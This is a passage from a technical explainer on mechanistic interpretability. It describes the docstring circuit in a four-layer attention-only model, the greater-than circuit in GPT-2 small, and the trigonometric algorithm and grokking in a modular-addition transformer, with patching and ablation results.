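A linear relationship is expected for the negative heads, because they suppress a name in proportion to how strongly the model predicts it. For the backup heads, it is consistent with the original observation that several of them already contributed slightly before the ablation. But three of the ten heads did not fit, so Ahmad and colleagues' single explanation does not yet cover the whole circuit. Both accounts imply that ablating a head in the intact model can understate its importance, and that its apparent importance depends on which other heads are still active.

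## Completing Python docstrings in a four-layer model

The IOI study left the MLPs of GPT-2 small in place without explaining them. Heimersheim and Janiak (2023), in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, avoided this problem by choosing a model with four layers, eight attention heads per layer, and no MLPs. Neel Nanda, who supervised their work in the winter 2022 cohort of MATS, had trained the model on natural language and Python code as one of a set of small open-source models. At least one later summary, *Case Study*, mistakenly places the circuit in GPT-2 small.

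### Finding the task and narrowing it

Heimersheim and Janiak looked through code for predictions that the four-layer model made much better than a similar three-layer model. The clearest case came from docstrings, the descriptions under the first line of a Python function. In one common style, the docstring has a line for each of the function's arguments (its inputs), in the same order as in the function's definition. Each line begins with ":param" and the argument's name.

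If a function takes the arguments load, size, files and last, and the docstring has already described load and size, the next ":param" should be followed by "files". On randomly generated functions of this kind, the four-layer model predicted the right name about 75% of the time. It could have done so in at least three ways:

- Docstring induction: find the argument described last ("size") in the definition and predict the one that follows it there.
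- Line counting: on the third line, predict the third argument.
- Inhibition: rule out names that have already occurred twice, and prefer earlier names among the rest.

Heimersheim and Janiak were fairly certain that the model uses both docstring induction and line counting to some extent, although either would be enough. They did not find out why. To study docstring induction alone, they added arguments to the definition that the docstring never mentions. A prompt in their format looks like this:

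```
def run(self, key, mode, load, size, files, last):
    """green table music

    :param load: river note
    :param size: paper hand
    :param
```

Docstring induction still gives "files", but line counting now gives "load" and inhibition gives "key". Accuracy fell to 56%, compared with 17% for guessing among the six names. The average logit difference, measured against the highest-scoring wrong name, was only 0.5. Part of the drop may come from the odd format, since ordinary docstrings rarely skip the first arguments. But the narrowing also means that the circuit explains only one of the ways the model completes ordinary docstrings.

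### Three corruption experiments

Heimersheim and Janiak traced the computation with activation patching on 50 prompts, using activations from corrupted prompts in which random words replaced some of the names. They first patched the residual stream at every layer and position, which showed where a piece of information was at each stage. Then they patched the output of every head at every position to find which heads had moved it.

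| Names replaced | Where the information matters | Heads that move it |
|---|---|---|
| "files" in the definition | At "files" until layer 3, then at the final "param" | 3.0 and 3.6 |
| "load" and "size" in the definition | At "size", then at the comma after it, then at "files", then at the final "param" | 1.4, then 2.0, then 3.0 and 3.6 |
| "load" and "size" in the docstring | At "size", and from layer 1 on at the final "param" | 1.4, then 3.0 and 3.6 |

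Nearly all of the effect came from "size". The model made little use of "load" in the definition and no use of it in the docstring, so it relies on the last described argument rather than on the whole sequence.

Together with the heads' attention patterns, these results give the following account of the example:

1. At the comma after "size" in the definition, head 1.4 attends back to "size" and copies information about it.
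2. At "files", head 2.0 attends to the comma and copies this information again. The residual stream at "files" now records that "size" came shortly before.
3. At "size" in the docstring, head 0.2 records that the preceding token was "param".
4. At the final "param", head 1.4 uses this record to find "size", as an induction head would, and copies information about it.
5. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 also act at the final "param". Their queries contain the information from step 4, and their keys at "files" contain the information from step 2. Because both concern "size", the heads attend to "files" and raise its logit.

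Heimersheim and Janiak called heads 3.0 and 3.6 argument movers, after the name movers of the IOI circuit. These heads attend to all the argument names, and only about twice as much to the right one, which fits the small logit difference.

The evidence for head 0.2 is weaker than for the others. None of the three corruptions changes the word "param", so patching cannot detect a head that responds to it. Heimersheim and Janiak found 0.2 by replacing the second "param" in a quick extra experiment and by looking for a first-layer head with a suitable attention pattern.

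Heads 0.5 and 1.2 also help. Head 0.5 mostly converts the current token's embedding into a form that later heads read. Patching it changed the logit difference by up to 1.1, but forcing it to attend only to its own position reduced the difference by less than 0.1. Head 1.2 has a small effect and appears to reduce the argument movers' attention to names in the docstring. That attention would otherwise make "size" a more likely wrong answer.

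The longest chain in this account has three heads, so it would fit into three layers. Nanda suggested in the comments that the three-layer model had too little data or capacity to learn the task, as he had trained these models on only 22 billion tokens, about 4 billion of them Python. Heimersheim and Janiak later found that a three-layer model with MLPs could do the task. The comparison that led them to the task therefore does not show that it needs four layers.

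### One head with several functions

Head 1.4 appears twice in the circuit. In the definition it acts as a fuzzy previous-token head, spreading its attention over the last few tokens, and in the docstring it acts as an induction head.

Heimersheim and Janiak tested what determines whether head 1.4 acts as an induction head or a previous-token head, using short prompts with the same token before and after three random words. At the second occurrence, a pure induction head would attend to the first of the three words, and a pure previous-token head to the last. When the repeated token was "param", the head showed the induction pattern. When it was a comma, the head attended mostly to the comma itself and the few tokens before it. For most ordinary words, such as "lemon", it attended only to the beginning-of-text token, which they interpreted as inactivity.

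The head's behavior depends on more than the current token. At a comma that follows an equals sign, the head switched to induction. This could help with definitions that give default values, such as "size=None, files=…", where the token just before the comma is not the argument's name.

In a follow-up from November 2023, researchers in MATS studied what head 1.4 does across the model's training data. They sampled 5,000 texts and classified about 5 million rows of the head's attention pattern, where a row records how the head distributes its attention from one position. They assigned a row to a behaviour only if that behaviour accounted for at least 95% of the attention. The largest group was rows where the head attended to the last few tokens, followed by rows where it was inactive and rows that fitted no category. For two of the tokens that start an indented line of code, about 87% of rows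 fitted no category. Many of these seemed to follow another regular pattern, in which the head attends from one line break to an earlier one with deeper indentation.

The researchers then wrote prompts for three of these behaviours and forced the head, at the relevant position, to attend only to the beginning of the text.

| Behaviour of head 1.4 | Right top prediction, intact | Right top prediction, ablated | Mean probability of the right token |
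|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 93% | 25% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Attending to deeper indentation | 100% | 4% | 0.55 → 0.11 |
| Attending to previous tokens | 100% | 80% | 0.87 → 0.40 |

All three behaviours matter to the model's predictions, at least on prompts designed to elicit them. The researchers suggested that the model saves parameters by using one head for several purposes, but they made little progress in working out how the head switches between them.

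Head 1.4 is probably not unusual in having several roles. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs of GPT-2 small. For each of the 144 heads, they inspected by hand the ten features that the head contributed to most, and they estimated that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles. The estimate depends on their judgement of which roles are unrelated, but it comes from the same model as the IOI circuit. A label like "name mover" therefore describes what a head does in IOI sentences and may not describe what it does elsewhere.

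### Position from the causal mask

In the example, both "load" and "size" follow a "param" in the docstring. A simple induction head at the final "param" should attend to them equally, but head 1.4 attends much more to "size", the more recent one, so it must have some information about position.

Head 1.4 seems to rely little on the obvious source of position information, the positional embedding, which is the part of the input vector that encodes a token's place. When Heimersheim and Janiak swapped the positional embeddings of the two names before they reached the head, its attention hardly changed.

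The other possible source is the causal mask, the rule that a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Suppose a head gives every token the same score s. At position i, counting from zero, it divides its attention among i + 1 tokens:

A_ij = e^s / ((i + 1) e^s) = 1 / (i + 1)

The attention to the first token is then 1/11 at position 10 and 1/31 at position 30. Since the head copies less from the first token at later positions, its output indicates how far into the text it is. Head 0.4 behaves approximately like this. When Heimersheim and Janiak swapped head 0.4's attention patterns at the two names, head 1.4 switched to attending more to "load". This is good causal evidence that head 1.4 gets its information about position from head 0.4.

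*Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) had already reported that a probe could predict a token's position from the activations of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained without positional embeddings. It conjectured that causal attention lets such models estimate how many tokens precede the current one. Head 0.4 is an example of this mechanism in a model that does have positional embeddings.

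Later work shows the effect in larger models, and its limits. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, studied Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, whose positional encoding represents only the distance between tokens. Attention in these models still depends on absolute position, and at the first five positions the causal mask accounted for between 49% and 80% of this dependence. Little of it remained after the first 25 tokens, as one would expect from a quantity like 1/(i + 1), which changes more and more slowly as i grows. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) reports experiments in which models with only a causal mask could learn to favour the beginning of a sequence but not other places. The mask is therefore a poor substitute for a full positional encoding, but head 1.4 only has to identify which of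 two names came later.

### How much the circuit explains

As a final test, Heimersheim and Janiak applied resampling ablation to all heads outside the circuit.

| Heads left intact | Right name predicted |
|---|---|
| The eight heads described above | 42% |
| These eight and 1.0 | 48% |
| These eight and 1.0, 0.1 and 2.3 | 58% |
| All 32 (the full model) | 56% |
| All except 0.0 and 2.2 | 72% |

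The eight heads recover 25 of the 39 percentage points by which the model beats guessing. Eleven heads slightly outperform the full model, but they don't completely explain it, because they omit 0.0 and 2.2, the two heads that Heimersheim and Janiak identified as making its answers worse. An explanation of the model's behaviour should include those two heads. An analysis of only the parts that solve the task should leave them out, in which case 72% is a better standard of comparison than 56%.

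It is also unclear whether heads 1.0 and 2.3 belong in the circuit, because they seemed to matter only when most other heads were ablated. Nor can the test show whether 0.2 and 0.4 belong. The corrupted prompts keep every "param" in its place, so these two heads produce nearly the same output on the corrupted prompts as on the originals, and swapping one output for the other changes little. The results support the claim that these heads form a circuit for the task, but do not establish that no other set of heads would qualify.

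The test covered only the list of heads, but the explanation also specifies how they connect. Heimersheim and Janiak had no software for testing individual connections. Conmy and colleagues, whose automated search rediscovered most of the heads, reconstructed the diagram with 37 connections and ran it. The mean logit difference was −1.6, compared with −0.62 for the eight heads with all connections between them and 0.48 for the full model. The proposed connections therefore omit much of the information that passes between the heads. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) also found that scores dropped considerably when they kept the heads intact only at the token positions named in the explanation, so the same heads evidently matter at other positions too.

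The circuit and the model can have similar success rates but give different answers. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) compared the eight heads with the model on 10,000 prompts in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*. With resampling, the circuit gave the same answer as the model in 47.2% of the cases that the model got right and 38.9% of those it got wrong. Mean ablation raised agreement on the right answers to 77.1%, but agreement on the wrong answers fell slightly to 35.8%.

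Some of the disagreements between the circuit and the full model suggest that the circuit is missing components. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched a million pairs of original and corrupted prompts for those on which the circuit's predictions differed most from the model's. Seven of the ten worst pairs had the same corrupted prompt, a function with "file" among its arguments. In all seven, the circuit's top prediction was "file", which did not occur in the prompt it was completing. The name could have come only from the replaced activations, so components outside the circuit can strongly affect which argument the model predicts.

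## Choosing a later year: the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small

The IOI and docstring circuits consist of attention heads that find a name and copy it. Completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" takes more than copying, because any number above 32 is correct and none appears in the text. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, traced how GPT-2 small does this and found that attention heads retrieve the start year while the last four MLPs do most of the comparing.

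### The task and its metrics

The prompts follow the template "The [noun] lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX". Hanna and colleagues filled it with 120 nouns for things that can have a duration, such as "war", "pilgrimage" and "marriage". The century XX ranged from 11 to 17 and the start year YY from 02 to 98.

GPT-2's tokenizer restricted which years Hanna and colleagues could use. It splits less common years into two tokens, so 1732 becomes "17" and "32", but it keeps common years whole, including multiples of 100 and years in the 20th century. Because "1700" is always a single token, "17" followed by "00" never appears when ordinary text is tokenized. They therefore left out all single-token years. They also left out the lowest and highest remaining start years in each century, so that every prompt had at least one right and one wrong answer.

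With many right answers, they could not use the difference between two logits. If p_y is the probability of the two-digit year y, their main metric is

probability difference = Σ_{y > YY} p_y − Σ_{y ≤ YY} p_y

A model that always answered "99" would do perfectly on this metric without reading the start year. The second metric therefore measures how abruptly the probabilities change there:

cutoff sharpness = p_{YY+1} − p_{YY−1}

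Both metrics range from −1 to 1. On 10,000 prompts, GPT-2 small averaged a probability difference of 81.7% and a cutoff sharpness of 6.0%, and its most likely year was always valid. The probabilities jumped just after the start year and fell again 15 to 20 years later. The fall probably reflects how long wars and pilgrimages last in the training data, so the model's output combines greater-than with some knowledge of durations.

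### Start years that end in 01

For path patching, Hanna and colleagues paired each prompt with a copy whose start year ends in 01, such as "The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17". A component that receives 01 instead of 32 should raise the probability of all years after 01, including the wrong answers from 02 to 32. Patching an important component therefore causes a definite error, which is easier to detect than a loss of information.

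The two sentences differ only in the start year, so patching between them cannot find the components that detect a span of time and the need for a later year.

### From the start year to the answer

Hanna and colleagues first patched the direct path from each of the 144 heads and 12 MLPs to the logits at the last position. MLPs 8 to 11 and head 9.1 had the largest effects. An MLP has no access to other positions, so other components must move the start year to the last position. The researchers then traced the inputs of the four MLPs. Each MLP relies heavily on the ones before it, MLP 9 also relies on head 9.1, and MLP 8 relies on heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11.

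For the example sentence, the circuit works like this:

1. At "32", MLPs 0 to 3 and three heads in the first layer process the token.
2. At the final "17", the seven heads listed above attend to "32" and copy information about it.
3. MLP 8 reads this information and passes its results mostly to later MLPs.
4. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of the years after 32. MLP 11 does the same, but mainly for about the first 50 years.

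The evidence for these roles comes partly from the logit lens, which multiplies a component's output by the matrix that normally converts the final residual stream to logits. The result shows which tokens the output would favour. The heads' outputs favoured the start year over every other token. Since the start year is a wrong answer, the heads evidently supply the number to compare with, and the MLPs do the comparison. The logit lens ignores layer normalization, but patching the direct paths of neurons in MLP 10 takes it into account and gave the same patterns.

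Hanna and colleagues also patched each MLP's direct path to the logits separately from its paths through later MLPs:

| Component | Drop in performance, direct path patched | Drop in performance, indirect paths patched |
|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | 14% | 39% |
| MLP 9 | 28% | 32% |
| MLP 10 | 56% | 16% |

MLP 11 is in the last layer, so it can affect the logits only directly. The comparison is spread over several layers, with earlier MLPs computing part of it and later ones using the result.

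### Testing the circuit

To test whether the circuit is sufficient, Hanna and colleagues ran the model on the 01 sentences and supplied the original sentences only along the circuit's paths, so the four MLPs also received misleading input from heads outside the circuit. The probability difference was 72.7%, which the paper gives as 89.5% of the full model's (the rounded figures give 89.0%). The cutoff sharpness was 8%, slightly higher than in the full model. Extending the circuit back to the input tokens, with only the listed early components supplying the heads' keys and values, lowered the probability difference to 71.5%. Unlike the IOI test, these tests also covered the MLPs.

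For the necessity test, they gave the 01 sentences to the circuit and the original sentences to everything else. The probability difference fell to −36.6%, so the model now gave more probability to years up to and including the start year than to later ones. This would be expected if the circuit responds to 01 by raising the probability of the years shortly after it, since most of these are too early for the original sentence. The result shows that the model depends on the circuit for the start year. It is weaker evidence about backup components like those in the IOI circuit, because a backup would have had to outweigh a circuit that was raising the probability of the wrong years.

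Alternative circuits of similar size and location scored very low unless they kept at least one complete path from the start year, through one of the heads and one of the MLPs, to the logits. An automated method in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) later produced a smaller circuit that performed comparably.

### Why greater-than takes many neurons

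Hanna and colleagues patched the direct path from each of MLP 10's 3,072 neurons to the logits and found that most had almost no effect on the task. They then examined the few that mattered.

Each neuron has an activation, which depends on the input, and a fixed output vector, which the activation scales. Let a_n(s) be the activation of neuron n for start year s, and let w_n(y) be the amount that one unit of activation adds to the logit of year y. Ignoring layer normalization, the neuron's contribution is

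a_n(s) · w_n(y)

The start year affects only the first factor. It can strengthen, weaken or reverse the neuron's pattern over the output years, but cannot change the pattern's shape. The greater-than task requires a step that moves with the start year. A neuron that raises all years from 41 onwards helps when the start year is 40. If it is equally active when the start year is 60, it raises the wrong answers from 41 to 60 as much as the right ones.

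A sum of neurons does not have this limitation:

Σ_n a_n(s) · w_n(y)

Different neurons can dominate for different start years, so the step in their combined effect can move. One of the important neurons always raises the scores of late years. Another has no effect for start years from about 10 to 50 and a distinct pattern of effects for other start years. The ten most important neurons together produced a rough greater-than pattern, and the top 100 or 200 produced a sharper one.

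Later studies of the task paid more attention to the heads than to the MLPs. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) gave the same prompts to Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All but the smallest reached about the same performance by the end of training. The only components the researchers followed through training were attention heads because, they wrote, the general role of MLPs in such tasks is poorly understood.

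*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) analyzed MLP 10 of GPT-2 small again, this time in terms of features learned by a transcoder. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input, with only a few of its features active at a time. The analysis again pointed to MLP 10, and to head 9.1 as the source of its information about the year. The three features that varied most between start years each responded to a range of years, raising the logits of later years and lowering those of earlier ones.

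A handful of these features recovered most of the model's performance on the task, while many more neurons were needed to reach the same level. Performance dropped sharply when the experimenters added the 24th feature, which raised all years about equally, and they also reported results without it. Even with that feature removed, the transcoder did not match the original MLP. It gives a simpler, approximate description of the computation, and the agreement on MLP 10 and head 9.1 supports the original circuit.

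### The ordering of the numbers

Hanna and colleagues expected the comparison to use an ordered representation of the years. They analyzed the residual stream entering MLP 8 with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Along the top two directions, the vectors for the 97 start years lay in numerical order around a curve. The outputs of the relevant heads had the same structure. The token embeddings were also mostly ordered, although the years 02 to 09 formed a separate cluster. The order seemed meaningful because earlier work on a small network trained on modular addition had found that such structure appears only when the network begins to generalize.

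Yet ablating the directions found by PCA barely changed GPT-2's performance. A more thorough method, LEACE, removes all information about the start year that a linear classifier could read from the heads' outputs. It lowered the probability difference from 81.7% to 64.7%, so most of the behaviour survived. Hanna and colleagues therefore had no causal evidence that the model uses the order. The result doesn't prove that the order is irrelevant, because linear erasure can leave information that an MLP, which is nonlinear, can still use.

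Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, found such evidence in a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used prompts like "The maximum of 60 and 10 is", preceded by one worked example. The numbers again lay on a curve in the model's internal space, but a single straight direction was enough to control the answer. One attention head in layer 14 copies the first number to the position of the second, where the residual stream then contains

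x = v₁ f₁(y₁) + v₂ f₂(y₂)

Here y₁ and y₂ are the two numbers, v₁ and v₂ are nearly perpendicular directions, and f₁ and f₂ convert each number into a distance along its direction. Neurons in the layer-14 MLP compare the numbers within limited ranges, and neurons in the next MLP combine these local comparisons into one that covers the whole range. Replacing the value along v₁ or v₂ with the value from another prompt could change which number the model picked. Freezing 12 neurons in these two MLPs made this effect much smaller.

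The finding does not contradict the negative result in GPT-2. Hindupur and colleagues showed that Qwen responds when they substitute another number along these directions, but they did not claim that it needs the directions. Hanna and colleagues tested for that need in GPT-2 with their erasure experiments. Qwen also only had to choose between two numbers in the prompt, while GPT-2 had to distribute probability over years that were not in the prompt. Neither study substituted values along a single direction in GPT-2, so the role of its ordered years remains open. But in both models, an attention head brings the numbers together and MLPs compare them.

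### When the circuit runs

Hanna and colleagues also tried other wordings of the prompt and other tasks. In the table, "recovers" refers to the share of the model's performance that remains when everything outside the original circuit receives 01 sentences.

| Prompt | Sensible answer | GPT-2 small's answer | Role of the original circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The war started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17 | Above YY | Above YY | Recovers 98.8% |
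| The price of that watch ranges from $ 17YY to $ 17 | Above YY | Above YY | Recovers 88.9% |
| 1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17 | Above YY | Above YY | Recovers 67.8% |
| 17YY is smaller than 17 | Above YY | Always YY | Not used |
| 1799, 1753, 1733, 1701, 16YY, 16 | Below YY | On both sides of YY | Not used |
| 1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703, 17 | 05 | Often one above the last number | Not used |
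| The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17 | Below YY | Above YY | Recovers over 90% |
| The war lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7 | Below YY | Above YY | Recovers over 90% |

For the increasing list, the model used the whole circuit plus MLP 7 and heads 6.1 and 7.11. Adding these three components raised recovery from 67.8% to 90.3%. Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, also found head 7.11 in GPT-2 small's circuits for continuing sequences of numerals, number words and months. At the last token, the head attends more to recent members of the sequence than to earlier ones, and removing it reduced the circuit's performance by 42% to 45% in each task. The extra components therefore probably help the model read a list, while the comparison still happens in the same MLPs.

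The prompt "17YY is smaller than 17" requires exactly the operation that the circuit performs, but GPT-2 used other heads and MLPs and repeated the start year. The circuit did run on the two prompts at the bottom of the table, where it should not have, and patching its components with 01 sentences improved the answers.

The circuit even runs when nothing in the text calls for a larger number. Hanna and colleagues gave the model random lists of years from one century. After short lists, it mostly predicted years later than the last one, using the same circuit. This preference faded as the lists grew longer and disappeared by the time they contained 20 years, presumably because a longer list gives better evidence that the order is random. GPT-2 small may therefore tend to predict a later year by default after a series of years, which would help explain the errors on the reversed prompts. Hanna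 and colleagues left open why the circuit activates in these cases.

### Between memorization and arithmetic

Hanna and colleagues concluded that the mechanism lies somewhere between memorization and general mathematical ability. Two findings favour general ability: the circuit works for prices and lists as well as year spans, and the model represents years in numerical order. But GPT-2 could not handle related operations such as less-than, and the experiments did not show that the ordering matters. The circuit could be a lookup table, in which attention heads pass the start year to MLPs, which then raise the logits of the years they have memorized as later. Hanna and colleagues still argued that the model does more than recall exact sentences, because it identifies the relevant number in different contexts and retrieves a matching set of answers.

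The tests with new prompts cannot show whether the circuit does arithmetic or looks up answers in a memorized table. They changed the wording, but the prompts still gave the first digits of a number and left a two-digit number to be filled in. A table of which two-digit numbers are larger than which would pass all the successful tests. The errors on reversed prompts are only weak evidence against arithmetic, since even a perfect comparison procedure gives wrong answers if something else triggers it at the wrong time. The tests do give information about when the circuit runs, which the 01 comparison could not trace.

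The neurons are better evidence about how the circuit computes. The important neurons and transcoder features cover broad, overlapping ranges of years, and their sum gives the right answer. This is more compact than a lookup table with a separate entry for each start year, but it is not a general rule for comparing numbers, because each part is tied to particular ranges.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) later found a similar mechanism for arithmetic in larger models. It studied prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and two Llama 3 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. A few attention heads carry the numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLPs in the middle and late layers produce the answer. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. Many of these neurons follow simple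 rules. One activates when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and makes the tokens in that range more likely. Several such neurons promote the right answer at once.

Nikankin and colleagues called this a "bag of heuristics" and argued that it is neither a proper algorithm nor memorization of individual sums. They classified 91% of the most important neurons for each operation as following at least one recognizable rule. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were not important for the other three, so the rules are partly specific to the operation. This makes it less surprising that GPT-2 small could have a mechanism for greater-than without one for less-than.

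Comparing quantities with units shows more clearly how partial rules fail. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked models with up to 32 billion parameters questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. Accuracy was high when the quantities were far apart and fell sharply when they were close. In the close cases, the true difference between the lengths, on a logarithmic scale, explained only 2% of the variation in how strongly Qwen3-4B-Base preferred one answer over the other. Two crude cues, which side has the larger number and which has the larger unit, explained 76%. Changing the model's internal representations of the differences in number and unit also steered its answers better than changing its representations of the two total quantities.

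Models may nevertheless compare plain numbers more precisely than they represent each one. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) used probes to estimate the size of each of two numbers from a model's activations. When the numbers differed by less than about 15%, comparing the estimates was no better than guessing. Probes trained to identify the larger number directly did much better in four of the seven open models. This suggests that these models compute the comparison as a separate step, as GPT-2 small appears to do in its late MLPs.

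## Addition modulo a prime and grokking

Hanna and colleagues could describe GPT-2 small's comparison of years only as the combined effect of many neurons. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) got further with a network that only adds two numbers modulo 113, reducing most of its computation to a short trigonometric formula.

Addition modulo 113 works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 50 + 80 is 130, which is 17 more than a full turn, so the answer is 17. The network receives three tokens, "a b =", and predicts the answer at "=". It is a one-layer transformer with four attention heads, 512 MLP neurons, a residual stream of 128 numbers and no layer normalization.

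### Memorizing first, generalizing later

Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. After about 1,400 epochs (passes through the training pairs), the network had memorized them but still did badly on new ones. Its accuracy on new pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 epochs. Alethea Power and colleagues had reported this kind of delayed jump in 2022 and named it grokking.

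The delay is puzzling because the network already gets every training pair right, so further training seems to have little left to change. Part of the explanation is weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step. It keeps pushing the network towards solutions with smaller weights, even after the network has fitted the training data.

### The trigonometric algorithm

For a whole number k, let w_k = 2πk/113. The network represents a number a as the point at angle w_k a on a circle. Adding 113 to a number changes its angle by exactly k full turns, so 130 and 17 share a point and the wrap-around needs no separate step. The main network in the study uses five such circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which Nanda and colleagues call the key frequencies.

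1. The embedding converts each input into the cosine and sine of its angle. Call the two angles x = w_k a and y = w_k b.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

   cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

   sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

3. The output weights compare the summed angle with the angle z = w_k c of each possible answer c:

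   cos(x + y − z) = cos(x + y) cos z + sin(x + y) sin z

For a given c, cos z and sin z are constants, so a matrix can compute this as a weighted sum of the two results from step 2.

Since x + y − z equals w_k(a + b − c), the logit of c adds up these cosines for all key frequencies, each with its own weight α_k:

logit(c) ≈ Σ_k α_k cos(w_k(a + b − c))

A cosine is never larger than 1. Because 113 is prime, each of these cosines equals 1 only if a + b − c is a multiple of 113, that is, only if c is the right answer.

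For 50 + 80 with k = 14, 50 lies at 70.1° and 80 at 328.1°, with full turns removed. These angles add up to 398.2°, or 38.2° after removing a full turn. The correct answer, 17, also lies at 38.2°, so the difference is zero and the score, its cosine, is 1. The wrong answer 18 lies at 82.8°, which is 44.6° away, so it scores 0.712. The table gives the scores for all five frequencies, weighted equally for simplicity.

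| k | c = 17 (right) | c = 18 | c = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.712 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.367 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.651 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.692 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.969 | −0.418 |
| Sum | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

The last column shows why one frequency would not be enough. At k = 14, the wrong answer 25 scores almost as high as the correct answer 17, so a little noise could make the network output 25. With the other frequencies added, the total score for 25 is well below the total for 17.

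### Evidence from weights, activations and ablations

A Fourier transform rewrites a sequence of values as a sum of waves. Nanda and colleagues applied it to the embedding matrix and found that only six of the 56 possible frequencies had a substantial component. The rest of the network made significant use of five of them. The matrix that maps the MLP neurons to the logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of those five frequencies. The remainder was less than 0.55% of the matrix's size.

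If the account is right, the MLP activations along each of these directions should be a multiple of cos(w_k(a + b)) or sin(w_k(a + b)). A single term of this form explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance in each direction. The formula for the logits, with five fitted weights, explained 95% of the variance across all 1.4 million logits (one for every combination of a, b and c).

Step 2 requires the network to multiply a function of a by a function of b. Attention can do this, because a head multiplies what it copies by an attention weight, and both can depend on the inputs. At "=", each head divides nearly all its attention between a and b, and its weight on a is approximately

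½ + α(cos(w_k a) − cos(w_k b)) + β(sin(w_k a) − sin(w_k b))

Two of the four heads also copy mainly the sine and cosine of the same frequency, so their output contains the required products for k = 35 and k = 52. The other two heads together only amplify the embedding, so the MLP must do the multiplication for the remaining frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found that 433 of its 512 neurons each closely followed a polynomial containing such products at a single frequency, but they did not explain how the neurons produce it.

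The ablations replaced parts of the network with the corresponding parts of the formula. The table gives the loss, which is higher when the network assigns less probability to the right answers. Guessing uniformly among 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted polynomials | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
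| Keep only the ten directions of the MLP activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

Most of the simplified versions of the network outperform the original, so they probably leave out noise rather than part of the mechanism. This is stronger evidence than the tests of the IOI and docstring circuits gave, partly because the task is small enough for researchers to run the network on every possible input.

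Four more training runs with different random starting weights led to the same algorithm, each with three or four key frequencies, though the frequencies differed between runs. Nanda and colleagues also varied the number of layers, the prime and the amount of training data, and concluded that every network that generalized after training with weight decay used some version of the algorithm. The cosine formula fit some of these networks less closely than others, explaining between 64% and 99% of the variance in the logits.

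### Measuring progress before the jump

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could look for it earlier in training. They defined two progress measures, which change gradually while test accuracy still looks flat.

- Restricted loss keeps only the constant term and the waves in a + b at the key frequencies, removes everything else from the logits and then computes the loss. It shows how well the trigonometric algorithm works on its own.
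- Excluded loss removes the key frequencies from the logits and keeps the rest. Nanda and colleagues computed it on the training pairs, where it shows how well the network does from memory alone.

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Begins to fall | Stays high |
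| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

During circuit formation, the network relies less and less on memory for the training pairs, although its training loss hardly changes. The trigonometric circuit is in place well before the test accuracy jumps, but the memorized part still disturbs the answers to new pairs. The jump comes during cleanup, when weight decay removes the memorized part. The sum of the squared weights falls during circuit formation and then drops sharply during cleanup.

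Experiments with other training conditions support this account. Without weight decay or another form of regularization, the networks did not grok, and in a typical run the excluded loss did not rise, which suggests that the circuit never formed. Dropout worked in place of weight decay, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights did not. Networks trained on 60% or more of the pairs generalized immediately, while those trained on 20% or less did not generalize within 40,000 epochs. Nanda and colleagues suggested that memorizing requires more weight with every additional pair, while the general solution requires the same amount. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) summarizes a similar explanation by Varma and colleagues, who proposed in 2023 that the general solution produces larger logits for the same total size of the weights.

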